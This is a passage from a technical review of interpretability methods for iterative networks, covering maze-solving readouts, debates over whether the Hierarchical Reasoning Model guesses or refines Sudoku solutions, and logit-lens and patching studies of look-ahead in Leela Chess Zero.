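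Medeiros tracked the share of route pixels that were detectable in 20 mazes over 50 steps. None were detectable until $t = 0.68$. The share then rose to 24.8% at 0.70 and 99.6% at 0.72, with the start, middle and end of the route appearing together. He compared this to a "eureka moment" and took it as evidence against step-by-step search.

The detector's threshold may be a simpler explanation. In a perfect blend, every route pixel fades from white to red at the same rate, and at $t = 0.7$ its green and blue values have dropped to 30% of full brightness. A detector that counted a pixel as red when those values were below 30% would find none of the route before that point and all of it just after, in every maze. Small errors would put some pixels below the threshold slightly early, which would account for the 24.8%. Medeiros doesn't give the detector's threshold, so this is an inference, but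 it fits his finding that the onset time did not vary between mazes. He also describes faint pink along the whole route before $t = 0.3$.

Even if the whole route appears at once, that does not rule out search either. Each step is a full forward pass through eight transformer blocks, and any search could happen inside a single pass. The network solved mazes almost as accurately with five steps as with 100, so its first few predictions may already have pointed to the full route. A better readout would show the predicted endpoint, $x_t + (1-t)v$, where $v$ is the network's prediction of $x_1 - x_0$.

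Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, used a readout of this type on video generators. They gave the models a picture of a maze and a prompt, and the models produced a video of an elf walking to a gift while avoiding frozen lakes. These generators begin with random noise and remove it in steps, with $t$ running from 1 down to 0, and the estimate of the finished video at any step is

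$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t \cdot v(x_t, t)$$

where $v$ is the network's predicted direction from clean video to noise. The team counted the moving pixels in each maze cell and compared the resulting map with the one from the finished video. On 163 mazes of size 4 × 4, the similarity had reached 93% by step 5 of 40.

When the team added fresh noise to an early estimate and let the model continue, the new route differed from the old by at most 25%, compared with 68% for videos that started from different noise. The early estimate therefore fixed most of the route. The team also scored early estimates with a simple program that was given the positions of the elf, the goal and the obstacles. On 4 × 4 mazes, choosing the two highest-scoring estimates after five steps gave a success rate of 90.7%, compared with 40.7% for choosing at random.

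Many of the routes settled at step 5 were wrong, and later steps mostly sharpened the image without correcting them. These models rarely seem to change a route once they have drawn it. Early pictures also depend on the image a model starts from. *GenPlanner* (2026) describes generators that start from random noise, refine it into a map of the route, and count any pixel above zero as part of the route. About half of the pixels in pure noise are above zero, so early pictures from such a model would show scattered "path" before any refinement had taken place.

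### Readouts with a known right answer

A maze solver's provisional answers are hard to grade because nobody knows in advance what its hidden state should contain at each iteration. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) chose a task with known intermediate answers, Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. They trained recurrent networks to predict a later grid from an earlier one, for example three moves on, without showing them the grids in between. They then applied the output stage to the intermediate hidden states and compared the resulting pictures with the true grids. They counted a picture as a match if at least 95% of its pixels were right.

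With three moves and three iterations, the average score was 0.99 out of 1. These networks had extra training that required the input and output stages together to reproduce the starting grid. This encouraged the hidden states to use a code that the output stage could read. Networks without the extra training scored 0.56, and networks that had it but used separate weights for each iteration scored 0.40. Every network in the comparison predicted the final grid with at least 99% accuracy, so a poor provisional picture is weak evidence that the network lacks the intermediate answer. A good picture depends partly on how the network was trained. The method failed on a larger chess network.

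### Swapping activations between mazes

Even an accurate readout might show information that the network never uses. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network used such information by patching its activations. Unlike a recurrent solver, their network made one forward pass per move to steer a mouse towards cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze. The team looked at pictures of these channels and picked out 11 that were active where the cheese was.

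They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from a different maze, and checked which move the network preferred at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Over 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, which was the control. Because the control figure is above zero, the channels must also carry information other than the cheese's position. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its position.

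The same approach could help determine how closely DT-Net follows dead-end filling. Its outputs match the algorithm's, but it may remove cells in a different order or later restore them. Suppose someone marks c as filled after round 2 in the small maze above. Dead-end filling would treat b as a new dead end, then a, and erase the whole route. A network that recomputes each cell from the maze at every iteration would restore c. To test DT-Net, a researcher would patch the state of a filled cell into one cell on the route and watch the next few readouts.

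## Sudoku: does the network backtrack or guess?

Programs that solve hard Sudoku puzzles usually make choices they may later have to undo, which dead-end filling never does. A Sudoku is a partly filled 9 × 9 grid, to be completed so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The classic method is backtracking, which *G-RRM* (2026) describes as a depth-first search. The program puts a legal digit in an empty cell, then moves to another. Whenever an empty cell has no legal digit left, the program undoes its most recent choice and tries a different one.

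*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small network whose provisional grids seemed to show the same behaviour, with the network running into conflicts and backing out of them. Two other teams later examined the network. One concluded that it guesses, and the other that it gradually refines an answer.

### A fast state and a slow one

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters, which is tiny beside a language model. It keeps two hidden states, a fast one, $z_L$, and a slow one, $z_H$. Each holds 512 numbers for every cell of the grid. At timestep $i$ they change as follows:

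$$z_L^i = f_L(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, x)$$

$$z_H^i = \begin{cases} f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^i) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } T \\ z_H^{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the encoded puzzle, and $f_L$ and $f_H$ are blocks of four transformer layers, the kind that language models use. With the usual setting of $T = 2$, the slow state updates after every two updates of the fast state. A segment consists of four fast updates and two slow ones, and the network runs up to 16 segments, or 32 slow updates. An output stage $f_O$ then turns the slow state into a probability for each digit in each cell.

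During training, the algorithm compares the output with the correct grid after every segment, not just the last. The output stage therefore learns to read intermediate states too, which makes the provisional answers more trustworthy.

The team modelled the two states on the brain and described the slow one as planning and the fast one as handling the details. That division doesn't explain why the network works, since Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, replaced the two blocks with a single eight-layer block and got about the same accuracy. *Less is More* (2025), which introduced a simplified successor called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), drops the brain analogy. It treats the slow state as the current proposed solution and the fast state as working memory.

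Wang and colleagues tested HRM on a collection they called Sudoku-Extreme. A conventional solver needs 22 backtracks on average for each of its puzzles. After training on 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them, HRM solved 55% of the test set. (The near-perfect Sudoku results in the same paper come from networks trained on 3.8 million puzzles.)

### Drawing the intermediate grids

To draw a grid at timestep $i$, Wang and colleagues applied one extra slow update and then the output stage:

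$$\bar{z}^i = f_H(z_H^i, z_L^i), \qquad \bar{y}^i = f_O(\bar{z}^i)$$

The extra update lets each drawn grid reflect the fast state's latest computation, but the run never makes this update. In the middle of a cycle, the fast state will change again before the slow one does, and at the end of a cycle, the slow state has already been updated from the fast one. Each drawn grid therefore shows the answer the network would give if it cut the cycle short, and the real slow state may never contain that answer.

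The pictures showed given digits in bold, cells that broke a rule in red, and cells that had changed since the previous timestep in grey. Wang and colleagues wrote that HRM's strategy in Sudoku "resembles a depth-first search approach", in which it appears to explore solutions and backtrack at dead ends. In 30 × 30 mazes, HRM appeared to explore several routes at once, eliminate the blocked or inefficient ones and then refine an outline of the solution. They said a definitive account of the algorithm was beyond the scope of their work.

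A red cell that later turns grey does look like a mistake being withdrawn, but a procedure with no search in it can draw the same thing. Suppose two empty cells in a row must hold a 3 and a 7, and a clue in another part of the grid settles which goes where. The procedure updates every cell at once, using only what the other cells contained a moment earlier:

| Step | Left cell | Right cell | What the picture shows |
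|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | two red cells |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | two changed cells, still red |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | one changed cell, no conflict |

At step 2, each cell moves away from the other's 3, and at step 3 the distant clue takes effect. The procedure never commits to a digit, keeps no list of choices and does not go back to an earlier position, even though the sequence looks like two failed attempts and a success.

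The readout also leaves out the information needed to identify a backtracking search. Such a search works on a partly filled grid, and the order in which it fills the cells determines what it undoes. HRM's output stage picks the most likely digit for every cell, so the drawn grid looks complete at every step and doesn't show which digits came first or which depend on others.

Ge and colleagues found that a well-trained HRM could solve Sudoku puzzles, including some difficult ones, in as few as two to four steps. That would be too few for a search that backtracks 22 times and undoes one choice per update, although a network could in principle examine many possibilities in parallel within one update.

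In the maze pictures, unfinished corridors can again be mistaken for competing routes, and several routes could coexist only briefly. When another team read out the answer after each segment, 24.7% of mazes had a valid route after the first segment and 88.7% after the second.

### Ten sudden jumps, one smooth curve

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, used the training loss to measure HRM's error after each segment. This loss is low when the network gives the correct digits high probabilities. Averaged over the test puzzles, the loss fell smoothly from segment to segment, as though the network were improving its answers bit by bit. On a single puzzle, however, the loss dropped quickly to a fairly low value, stayed flat for many segments, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never did.

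Both curves are correct. Suppose ten puzzles each begin with 20 wrong cells. In puzzle 1, all 20 stay wrong until step 1, when they all become right at once. In puzzle 2, this happens at step 2, and so on up to puzzle 10.

| Step | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 7 | Puzzle 10 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
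| 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average falls by two cells per step, although no puzzle ever has 16, 12 or 8 wrong cells. Ten puzzles that each corrected two cells at every step would produce the same averages, so you cannot tell from the average alone whether the puzzles were solved suddenly or gradually.

One remedy is to line up the puzzles by the step at which each was solved. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, did this for TRM on 1,000 very hard puzzles. They measured how far the slow state moved at each step relative to its size:

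$$\delta(t) = \frac{\lVert z_H(t) - z_H(t-1) \rVert}{\lVert z_H(t-1) \rVert}$$

For puzzles that took more than 16 steps, the median change in the slow state was 0.24 in the step before the solution and 0.88 in the step that produced it. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the slow state changed more in the solving step than in any earlier step. Afterwards it almost stopped changing. The jump therefore appears in the hidden state as well as in the answer, at least in HRM's close relative.

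A threshold is also unlikely to explain the sudden drop in HRM's loss, though one may explain why routes appear abruptly in Medeiros's image generator. The loss uses the probabilities themselves, so it would reflect a gradual rise in confidence before any digit changed.

The flat stretch in the loss shows only that the answer from the output stage isn't improving. Ren and Liu take it as a sign that most segments make no substantial progress. But the output stage reads only the slow state, and only in the way it was trained to, so the loss would also stay flat if the network were ruling out possibilities in the fast state or in a form the output stage doesn't use.

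### Settling on a wrong answer

Ren and Liu also plotted the path of the hidden state across segments. They used principal component analysis to reduce each state to two coordinates, and found four patterns:

- The state reaches the solution within the first few segments.
- It lingers in one region for many segments, then leaps away and finds the solution at once.
- It wanders or oscillates, and the error stays high.
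- It settles at a fixed point whose grid is wrong.

In one puzzle of the second kind, the researchers started the network from many different points on the two-dimensional map. States that began near the correct fixed point reached it in one or two segments. States that began nearer to a wrong one moved towards it and stayed for a long time or permanently. The researchers chose these starting states rather than taking them from an ordinary run, and the states cover only a flat slice of a space with thousands of dimensions. Still, the experiment shows that the wrong fixed point attracts nearby states, which a plotted path alone would not show.

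Such a point may attract the network because its grid contains few visible conflicts. Ren and Liu counted them with the formula

$$E = \sum_u \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\; n_{d,u} - 1)$$

where $u$ runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and $n_{d,u}$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. Take a finished grid and swap two digits that share a row and a box. The row and the box still contain every digit once, but each of the two columns now has a duplicate, so $E = 2$. In the puzzle they mapped, $E$ was low at the wrong fixed point, rose slightly on the way to the correct one and then fell to zero. A process that only ever reduced conflicts would get stuck there. Ren and Liu say that it would be premature to conclude that HRM minimises this quantity, and $E$ has a blind spot, because it also equals zero for a legal grid that ignores the puzzle's clues.

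Ren and Liu consider wrong fixed points the main limit on HRM's accuracy in Sudoku, but other recordings make that doubtful. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tracked the slow state on 200 puzzles. On the 93 that HRM solved, the state's movement per segment shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09. On the 107 that it failed, the states stayed scattered and kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang say this matches the wrong fixed points, but a state that keeps oscillating hasn't settled anywhere. It fits Ren and Liu's third pattern better than their fourth, unless the state is circling close to a wrong answer.

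Many of the apparent failures may be puzzles the network hasn't finished solving. When Krishna and colleagues let TRM run for 512 steps instead of the usual 16, the share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5%. Of the 408 puzzles unsolved at step 16, the network solved 283 later, typically around step 62. On the 125 it never solved, the hidden state kept changing substantially to the end. TRM is a different network, so these figures don't measure how often HRM gets trapped, but they show that a wrong answer at step 16 is poor evidence of a fixed point.

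### Failing with one empty cell

HRM can also lose a correct solution, even on very easy puzzles. Ren and Liu took completed grids and erased a single row or just one cell. On some of these puzzles, HRM found the right answer in the first segments and then changed it to a wrong one. It kept correct answers only about 75% of the time. In rarer cases, it never produced a correct grid, even with only one cell empty. Nothing in the design protects the given digits, so the network can overwrite them too.

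They trace this to the way HRM learns. To save memory, the training algorithm uses only the last update of each state in a segment to calculate how to adjust the weights. This shortcut assumes that the solution is a fixed point. But HRM was trained only on very hard puzzles and got little training on nearly finished grids. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the answers filled in, fixed the failures on simple puzzles and stopped the drift away from correct answers.

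HRM and TRM rarely lose a correct solution to a hard puzzle. In Ren and Liu's tests on Sudoku-Extreme, HRM kept a correct answer once it had one. TRM solved 875 puzzles within 512 steps. It kept the solution for 859 of them and lost it only temporarily for the other 16.

HRM's failure on a puzzle with one empty cell is strong evidence against textbook backtracking. A backtracking program would solve such a puzzle immediately, because it never changes the clues and only one digit fits. HRM could still use some search-like process on the kind of puzzle it trained on, but it has not learned a general procedure for Sudoku.

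### More guesses and better ones

If HRM guesses, giving it more attempts should help. Ren and Liu produced extra attempts in two ways. They relabelled the digits, for example by exchanging every 3 with every 7, and translated the answer back afterwards. They also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in the second half of training. They then chose the most common answer among the runs that halted before the limit. To improve each attempt, they also used the easier training puzzles described above.

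| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% |
| Saved versions and relabelling | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The names of the digits make no difference to the logic of a Sudoku, and HRM had trained on relabelled puzzles. Yet nine relabelled copies raised its accuracy by 18 percentage points, so its success on a given puzzle must depend partly on arbitrary details of how the puzzle is written.

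Ren and Liu also argue that extra attempts matter less to someone who reasons carefully, so the gains suggest guessing. This argument is weaker, because a systematic search can also benefit from extra attempts. For example, a conventional backtracking program might try digits in order from 1 to 9 under a time limit. Relabelling the digits changes the order in which it tries the possibilities, so it may run out of time on a puzzle under one labelling but solve it under another.

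*Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) has since surpassed the 96.9%, reporting 99.8% on Sudoku-Extreme for a network trained so that solutions become attracting fixed points. The network runs for many steps from several random starting states, then selects among the results based on how fully each run has settled.

### Erasing, freezing and swapping the states

Rodrigues and Kang intervened on each of HRM's two hidden states separately, by setting it to zero, stopping it from updating, or replacing it with the state from a different puzzle. The table gives the change in percentage points, with segments numbered from 0 to 15. For Sudoku, the measure is the share of correct cells, including those given in the puzzle, which was about 80% without intervention. For mazes, it is the share of valid routes, which was about 93% without intervention.

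| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Maze, slow state | Maze, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroed in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeroed once, largest loss reported | −26.0 | no more than −1.0 | −38.5 | no more than −4.5 |
| Frozen from segment 4 | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Replaced in segment 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replaced in segment 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

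In Sudoku, the slow state carries the current answer. Replacing it in the last segment with the slow state from another puzzle left about 12% of cells correct, close to the roughly one in nine on which two unrelated solutions agree. The output also shifted towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the original clues. Replacing the fast state had almost no effect. But zeroing the fast state in every segment did as much damage as zeroing the slow one, so the network needs both.

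In mazes, the two states partly swap roles. The fast state holds the route while the network builds it, and the slow state matters most at the end, when the network outputs its answer. Zeroing the fast state a single time did little harm, but replacing it with one from another maze ruined about half of the routes, apparently because the network can rebuild a missing state more easily than it can ignore a misleading one.

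These are the strongest results on what each state does, and they fit the suggestion in *Less is More* that the slow state is a proposed solution, at least for Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang go further and describe HRM as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement". For Sudoku, their main evidence that the refinement is gradual comes from averages across puzzles. Freezing the slow state from segment 1 lowered performance by 9.1 points, and freezing it later lowered performance less. That would happen if every puzzle improved a little in each segment, but also if each puzzle jumped to its solution at a different time, because an earlier freeze would stop more puzzles before they jumped.

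The same goes for an experiment in which they moved the slow state through time. Copying it from segment 9 into segment 2 of the same puzzle raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while copying it from segment 10 into segment 15 lowered it by 0.6. They interpret this as a sign that the state improves steadily. But the first change also gives the network seven more segments to finish, and the second takes five away, so the accuracy of a network that guesses would rise and fall too. If each segment refined the answer, a state from segment 15 should have helped more than one from segment 9, yet it added only 0.6 points.

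### Constraints that the network may not use

The phrase "constraint-aware" is based on linear probes that Rodrigues and Kang trained on the slow state to predict whether a cell's digit clashed with another in its row, column or box. The probes were right about 88% of the time by the last segment, up from 74% after the first. Maze probes for a valid route reached 96%.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. For example, a probe for whether each cell was correct scored 82.5% at the end, but about 80% of the cells were correct by then, so always predicting "correct" would have scored nearly as well.

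They then removed each probe's direction from the hidden state. If $w$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the operation is

$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot w)\,w$$

This deletes whatever the state contained along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen directions. The effects on both Sudoku and mazes were small, and removing the probe directions did no more harm than removing random ones. The probes had found information about conflicts, but this test gave no evidence that the network used it in that form. The network may store the same information in several places, so that deleting one copy changes little.

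Rodrigues and Kang also trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Deleting the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and deleting 50 at random lowered it by 3.4. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state. Most of the damage may instead have come from the autoencoder's own errors, because the experiment replaced the network's real state with an imperfect reconstruction before continuing the run, then compared the result with an unmodified run. In a differently trained HRM, the losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points, as expected if the choice of features hardly mattered. Running the network on the reconstruction with no features deleted would show how much of the loss comes from the reconstruction itself.

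Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, are more cautious about decoded grids. They drew the grids of HRM and TRM after the first step and found much of the final structure already there. They call these pictures observational and used them only to choose which steps to study. To test which cells influence later ones, they added random noise to a single cell's hidden state and measured where the effects appeared. In HRM's slow state, 37% of the resulting change stayed within the altered cell's 3 × 3 box, compared with 11% if it had spread evenly. The box includes the altered cell, so part of the 37% is noise that stayed in that cell. The slow state appears to work on nearby cells first and spread information across the grid over repeated updates, which does not fit its description as a global planner. Backtracking, refinement and guessing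 could all work this way.

### Telling the three apart

Much of the dispute over whether the network guesses or refines its answer arises because the studies measured different things. Ren and Liu followed individual puzzles to see when the answer became right, while Rodrigues and Kang mostly averaged over puzzles to see which state held the answer. A network could keep a complete candidate grid in its slow state, as the swapping experiments suggest, and still replace it in one jump, as the individual curves show. The accounts do conflict over what happens during the flat stretch. Each segment should bring the solution closer if the network is refining its answer, but most should not if it is guessing.

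Backtracking has the least support of the three. The evidence for it is how decoded grids look, and no published intervention on HRM has tested it directly. A researcher could test it by patching, because the slow state has a separate vector for each cell. They would pick an empty cell with two possible digits, one of which leads to a contradiction several deductions later, and use a conventional solver to list the cells whose digits follow from the wrong choice. They would then run HRM with the wrong digit added as a clue, patch that cell's vector into a run on the original puzzle, and decode the grid after each update.

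If the network backtracks, the wrong digit's consequences should appear in the listed cells and lead to a conflict. The digit and its consequences should then disappear together, while unrelated cells stay the same. If it refines, the surrounding cells should start to correct the digit straight away, and the number of conflicts should fall step by step. If it guesses, the next changes should bear little relation to the solver's list, and the whole grid should either change suddenly or stay stuck. Patching in random vectors of the same size would show how much disruption any change of that size causes. Researchers would have to examine the results one puzzle at a time, since averaging could again make sudden changes look gradual.

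A separate experiment could test whether the network makes hidden progress during the flat stretch. It would take two snapshots from one puzzle's run, one early in the flat stretch and one late, make many copies of each with a little noise added, and count how many more segments each copy needs. The late copies should need as many as the early ones if the network is making independent guesses, but fewer if it is making progress. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) uses a similar set-up, keeping the network and the puzzle fixed and varying only the starting state.

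When Krishna and colleagues altered TRM's state by one part in 10,000 during unfinished runs, the difference between the altered and original states grew as large as the state within a few steps, even when they chose the direction of the change at random. This sensitivity makes the backtracking account harder to support, because an orderly search needs a reliable record of what it has already tried.

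## Chess: solutions found in middle layers and then lost

HRM can lose a correct Sudoku answer by running the same layers again after finding it. A network that runs each layer only once can also lose an answer. The best-studied example is the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Leela normally uses this network to guide a search program that explores many continuations. Most of the experiments below leave out the search program and examine the network's policy, which gives a probability for every legal move after a single forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) put the policy's rating without search at over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

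The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so each square has its own vector of 768 numbers. The output stage scores a move using the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

### The logit lens

A logit is the raw score a network gives an option before converting the scores to probabilities. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied the final stage of the language model GPT-2 to its earlier layers and found that the resulting predictions often made sense. The post, *interpreting GPT*, called this readout the logit lens. It resembles the maze readout after each iteration, except that the steps are layers. For layer $\ell$ the formula is

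$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W \cdot \text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, LN rescales it to a standard size, and $W$ holds the output weights that produce one logit per option. If $z_m$ is the logit of option $m$, softmax gives it the probability $e^{z_m} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$.

In GPT-2, each layer adds its result $u$ to a running state, so the last state is

$$h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L$$

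The lens therefore shows what the network would output if every later layer added nothing. It often works because all the layers write to the same running state. But it can be wrong, because training fits $W$ only to $h_L$, and a later layer may convert or cancel what an earlier one wrote. The toy network's false "left" had a similar cause. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

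Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, had to adapt the lens for Leela, which rescales the running state after each addition:

$$h \leftarrow \text{LN}(\alpha h + u)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant. Each layer does this twice, first with the output of an attention step, which moves information between squares, and then with the output of a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. To read a layer, the team set every later $u$ to zero but kept the later rescalings, without their constant offsets. They then passed all 64 vectors to the output stage. They chose not to use the trained lenses that other researchers use on language models, because those are trained to reproduce the final output and would tend to hide any disagreement with it.

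### Three moves in one position

In one of the team's puzzles, the player to move can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate on the next move. The table follows that move and two of the roughly 40 alternatives.

| After layer | Queen takes f1 (solution) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.02% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
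| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The solution leads after every layer from 0 to 13, yet the network's final choice is to retreat the queen to c8, which loses.

The gap between two moves' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. After layer 12, the solution's logit is higher than the retreat's by ln(88.3 / 0.07), or about 7.1. This lead falls to 2.5 after layer 13, and in the output the retreat is ahead by 1.9, so the last two layers contribute almost equally to the reversal. A picture showing only the top move would show the whole change in the last layer.

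### From captures to checks to the solution

Sandmann and colleagues entered every layer's readout in a tournament to measure how well it plays. The readout of the input, before any layer had run, earned an Elo rating of 351. The rating was 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. These ratings depend on the lens as well as the layer, and a layer may encode better moves than its readout plays. The small gain between layers 5 and 10 therefore doesn't show that the network makes little progress there.

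The readouts' ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking until the last few layers, while the policy's overall certainty stays about the same throughout. The network therefore seems to reorder the moves rather than becoming steadily more confident in an early favourite.

In another puzzle, the solution is to sacrifice the knight with a check on g3, then mate with the rook on h6. The input readout favours queen moves of all kinds, and captures lead after layers 0 to 5. The knight check leads after layers 6 to 8, but a losing queen check leads with 49% after layer 9. The knight check leads again after layer 11, falls behind a rook move for one layer, and finishes with 88%. In some other puzzles the solution leads almost from the start, and in others it has almost no probability until the last few layers.

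The leading move after layer 12 is rook to h6, which gives mate once the knight is gone. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it has a separate purpose, such as pinning a pawn. But Leela also appears to store information about future moves on the squares where they land, and the output stage scores a move from the squares where it starts and ends. The lens might therefore give a high score to a move that Leela is only storing for later. This is only a conjecture, but if it's right, the lens could show a change of preference that never took place.

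### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

The evidence for stored future moves comes from Jenner and colleagues. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. Each player's turn counts as a move, so the third move is the solver's second.

For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the largest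 effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The network also has a route by which information about the third move could reach the first. Each attention step has 24 heads, and each head has a weight for every pair of squares that controls how much information passes between them. In one head in layer 12, the weight from the third move's landing square to the first move's was often the largest of all 4,096. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero together had much less effect.

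A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line. The patching and ablation are stronger evidence than the probe because they changed Leela's output.

These results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Cruz likewise found that look-ahead varied greatly with the position in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In some positions the network processed information about the board up to seven moves ahead, and Cruz found evidence that it considered more than one line.

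### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranks first after an earlier layer but not in the output. The network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the team's other figures imply that about 450 of the failures were forgotten puzzles. Four other Leela networks also had forgotten puzzles.

For closer study, the team applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to the full Lichess collection, but selected forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves were played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones under the original criteria. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the main line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

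In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the main line involves a sacrifice, and more than three-quarters of the correct first moves are checks. In 68.3% of cases the network instead chooses a quiet move, one that doesn't force the opponent's reply.

When the team repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles, the effects were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 puzzles they could test, 85.9% met that standard. In the queen puzzle above, cutting the single attention weight reduced the solution's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Some of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on an untrained network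 also did worse on the forgotten ones.

### Could a middle layer be right by luck?

A puzzle counts as forgotten if just one earlier layer gets it right, which is likely to happen by chance. If each of the 14 layers before the last had an independent 5% chance of picking the correct move, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, of puzzles. Real layers aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but the count still needs a control for chance.

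In the queen puzzle, the four available queen captures share 98% of the probability after layer 0. The solution is one of them, so a crude preference for capturing with the queen is enough to rank it first, and its early appearance is not evidence that the network has found the mate.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network found these solutions by luck. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the solution was the top move after layer 13, then cut the look-ahead weight and read the policy at that layer. The solution lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles. It lost first place in 9.8% when they cut the other 4,095 weights together, and in 5.8% when they cut only the strongest of those. When they cut the look-ahead weight and a matching weight in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the equivalent control.

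In many of these puzzles, then, the solution leads because of look-ahead. The team treats the percentages as lower bounds, since the same information can reach the first move by other routes. The test doesn't cover 4,867 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, because the solution did not lead after layer 13 in those. In some of them, early layers may have found the solution by luck.

### Does skipping layers create an artificial state?

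The lens gives the output stage a state it never receives in normal play, so a "solution" could be an artefact of the readout. To check one of their choices, the team restored the constant offsets they had removed. The share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer, and the set of forgotten puzzles stayed nearly the same.

The solved puzzles are stronger evidence that the network's state is not scrambled at layer 13. The readout after that layer picks the correct first move in 76.7% of them, even though a weaker version of Leela fails these puzzles, and a scrambled state could hardly produce that result. The evidence is much weaker for the early layers, whose readouts play badly.

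The team also read the state within the last layer, after its attention step, when only one feed-forward step remains. The solution still leads there in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. This readout skips the last feed-forward step, whose output is far larger than that of any earlier one, so the output stage may depend heavily on it. The readout shows that the solution is available just before the end, but the network never plays a move from that state.

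### Steering against safe play

To explain the quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured what each layer's policy favours. They took their measures, such as king safety and threats, from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, which scored positions with handwritten rules. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ after layer $\ell$ and $\Delta c_m$ is the change that the move makes to a measure $c$, the layer's preference is

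$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m$$

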